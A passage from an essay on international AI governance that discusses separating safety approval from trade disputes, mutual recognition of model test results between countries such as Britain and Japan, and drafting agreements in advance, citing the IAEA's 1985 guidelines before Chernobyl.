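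Laws can help keep safety separate from trade. A legislature could allow a regulator to withdraw a model's approval only for safety reasons, and require it to publish those reasons. Governments can also negotiate over chips separately, though a president can always link safety and trade again, as Trump did with Canada.

Leverage depends on cooperation between countries as well as on law. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a possible "contagion effect" in which each recognition agreement puts companies outside it at a disadvantage. Those companies then press their own governments to join the agreement or negotiate another. If Britain, Canada and Japan all accepted the same test results, a developer elsewhere might ask its government to seek a similar arrangement.

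Governments only partly control whether harm can be measured. They can pay for research and require developers to keep records that would let a victim trace an agent, but they can't decide when scientists will work out how a test score relates to real danger.

Countries can start accepting each other's decisions before they fully meet every condition. Nicolaidis and Shaffer identify four things countries can adjust: how similar their systems must be at the outset, how automatically they accept each other's decisions, what the agreement covers, and what checks follow. For example, Britain could spend a year accepting only Japan's hacking tests on open models and rerunning a tenth of them. If the results held up, it could rerun fewer and accept other kinds of test. The British testers would then rely less on personal trust and more on their knowledge of how the Japanese institute worked.

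No policy will remove AI's military value, and diplomats cannot easily persuade rivals that they share an interest. The earlier agreements suggest that this may take a serious accident. But diplomats can prepare a text in advance. In 1985, a year before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that cross borders. Negotiators had those guidelines to build on after the accident, which helps to explain how they finished the convention in five months.
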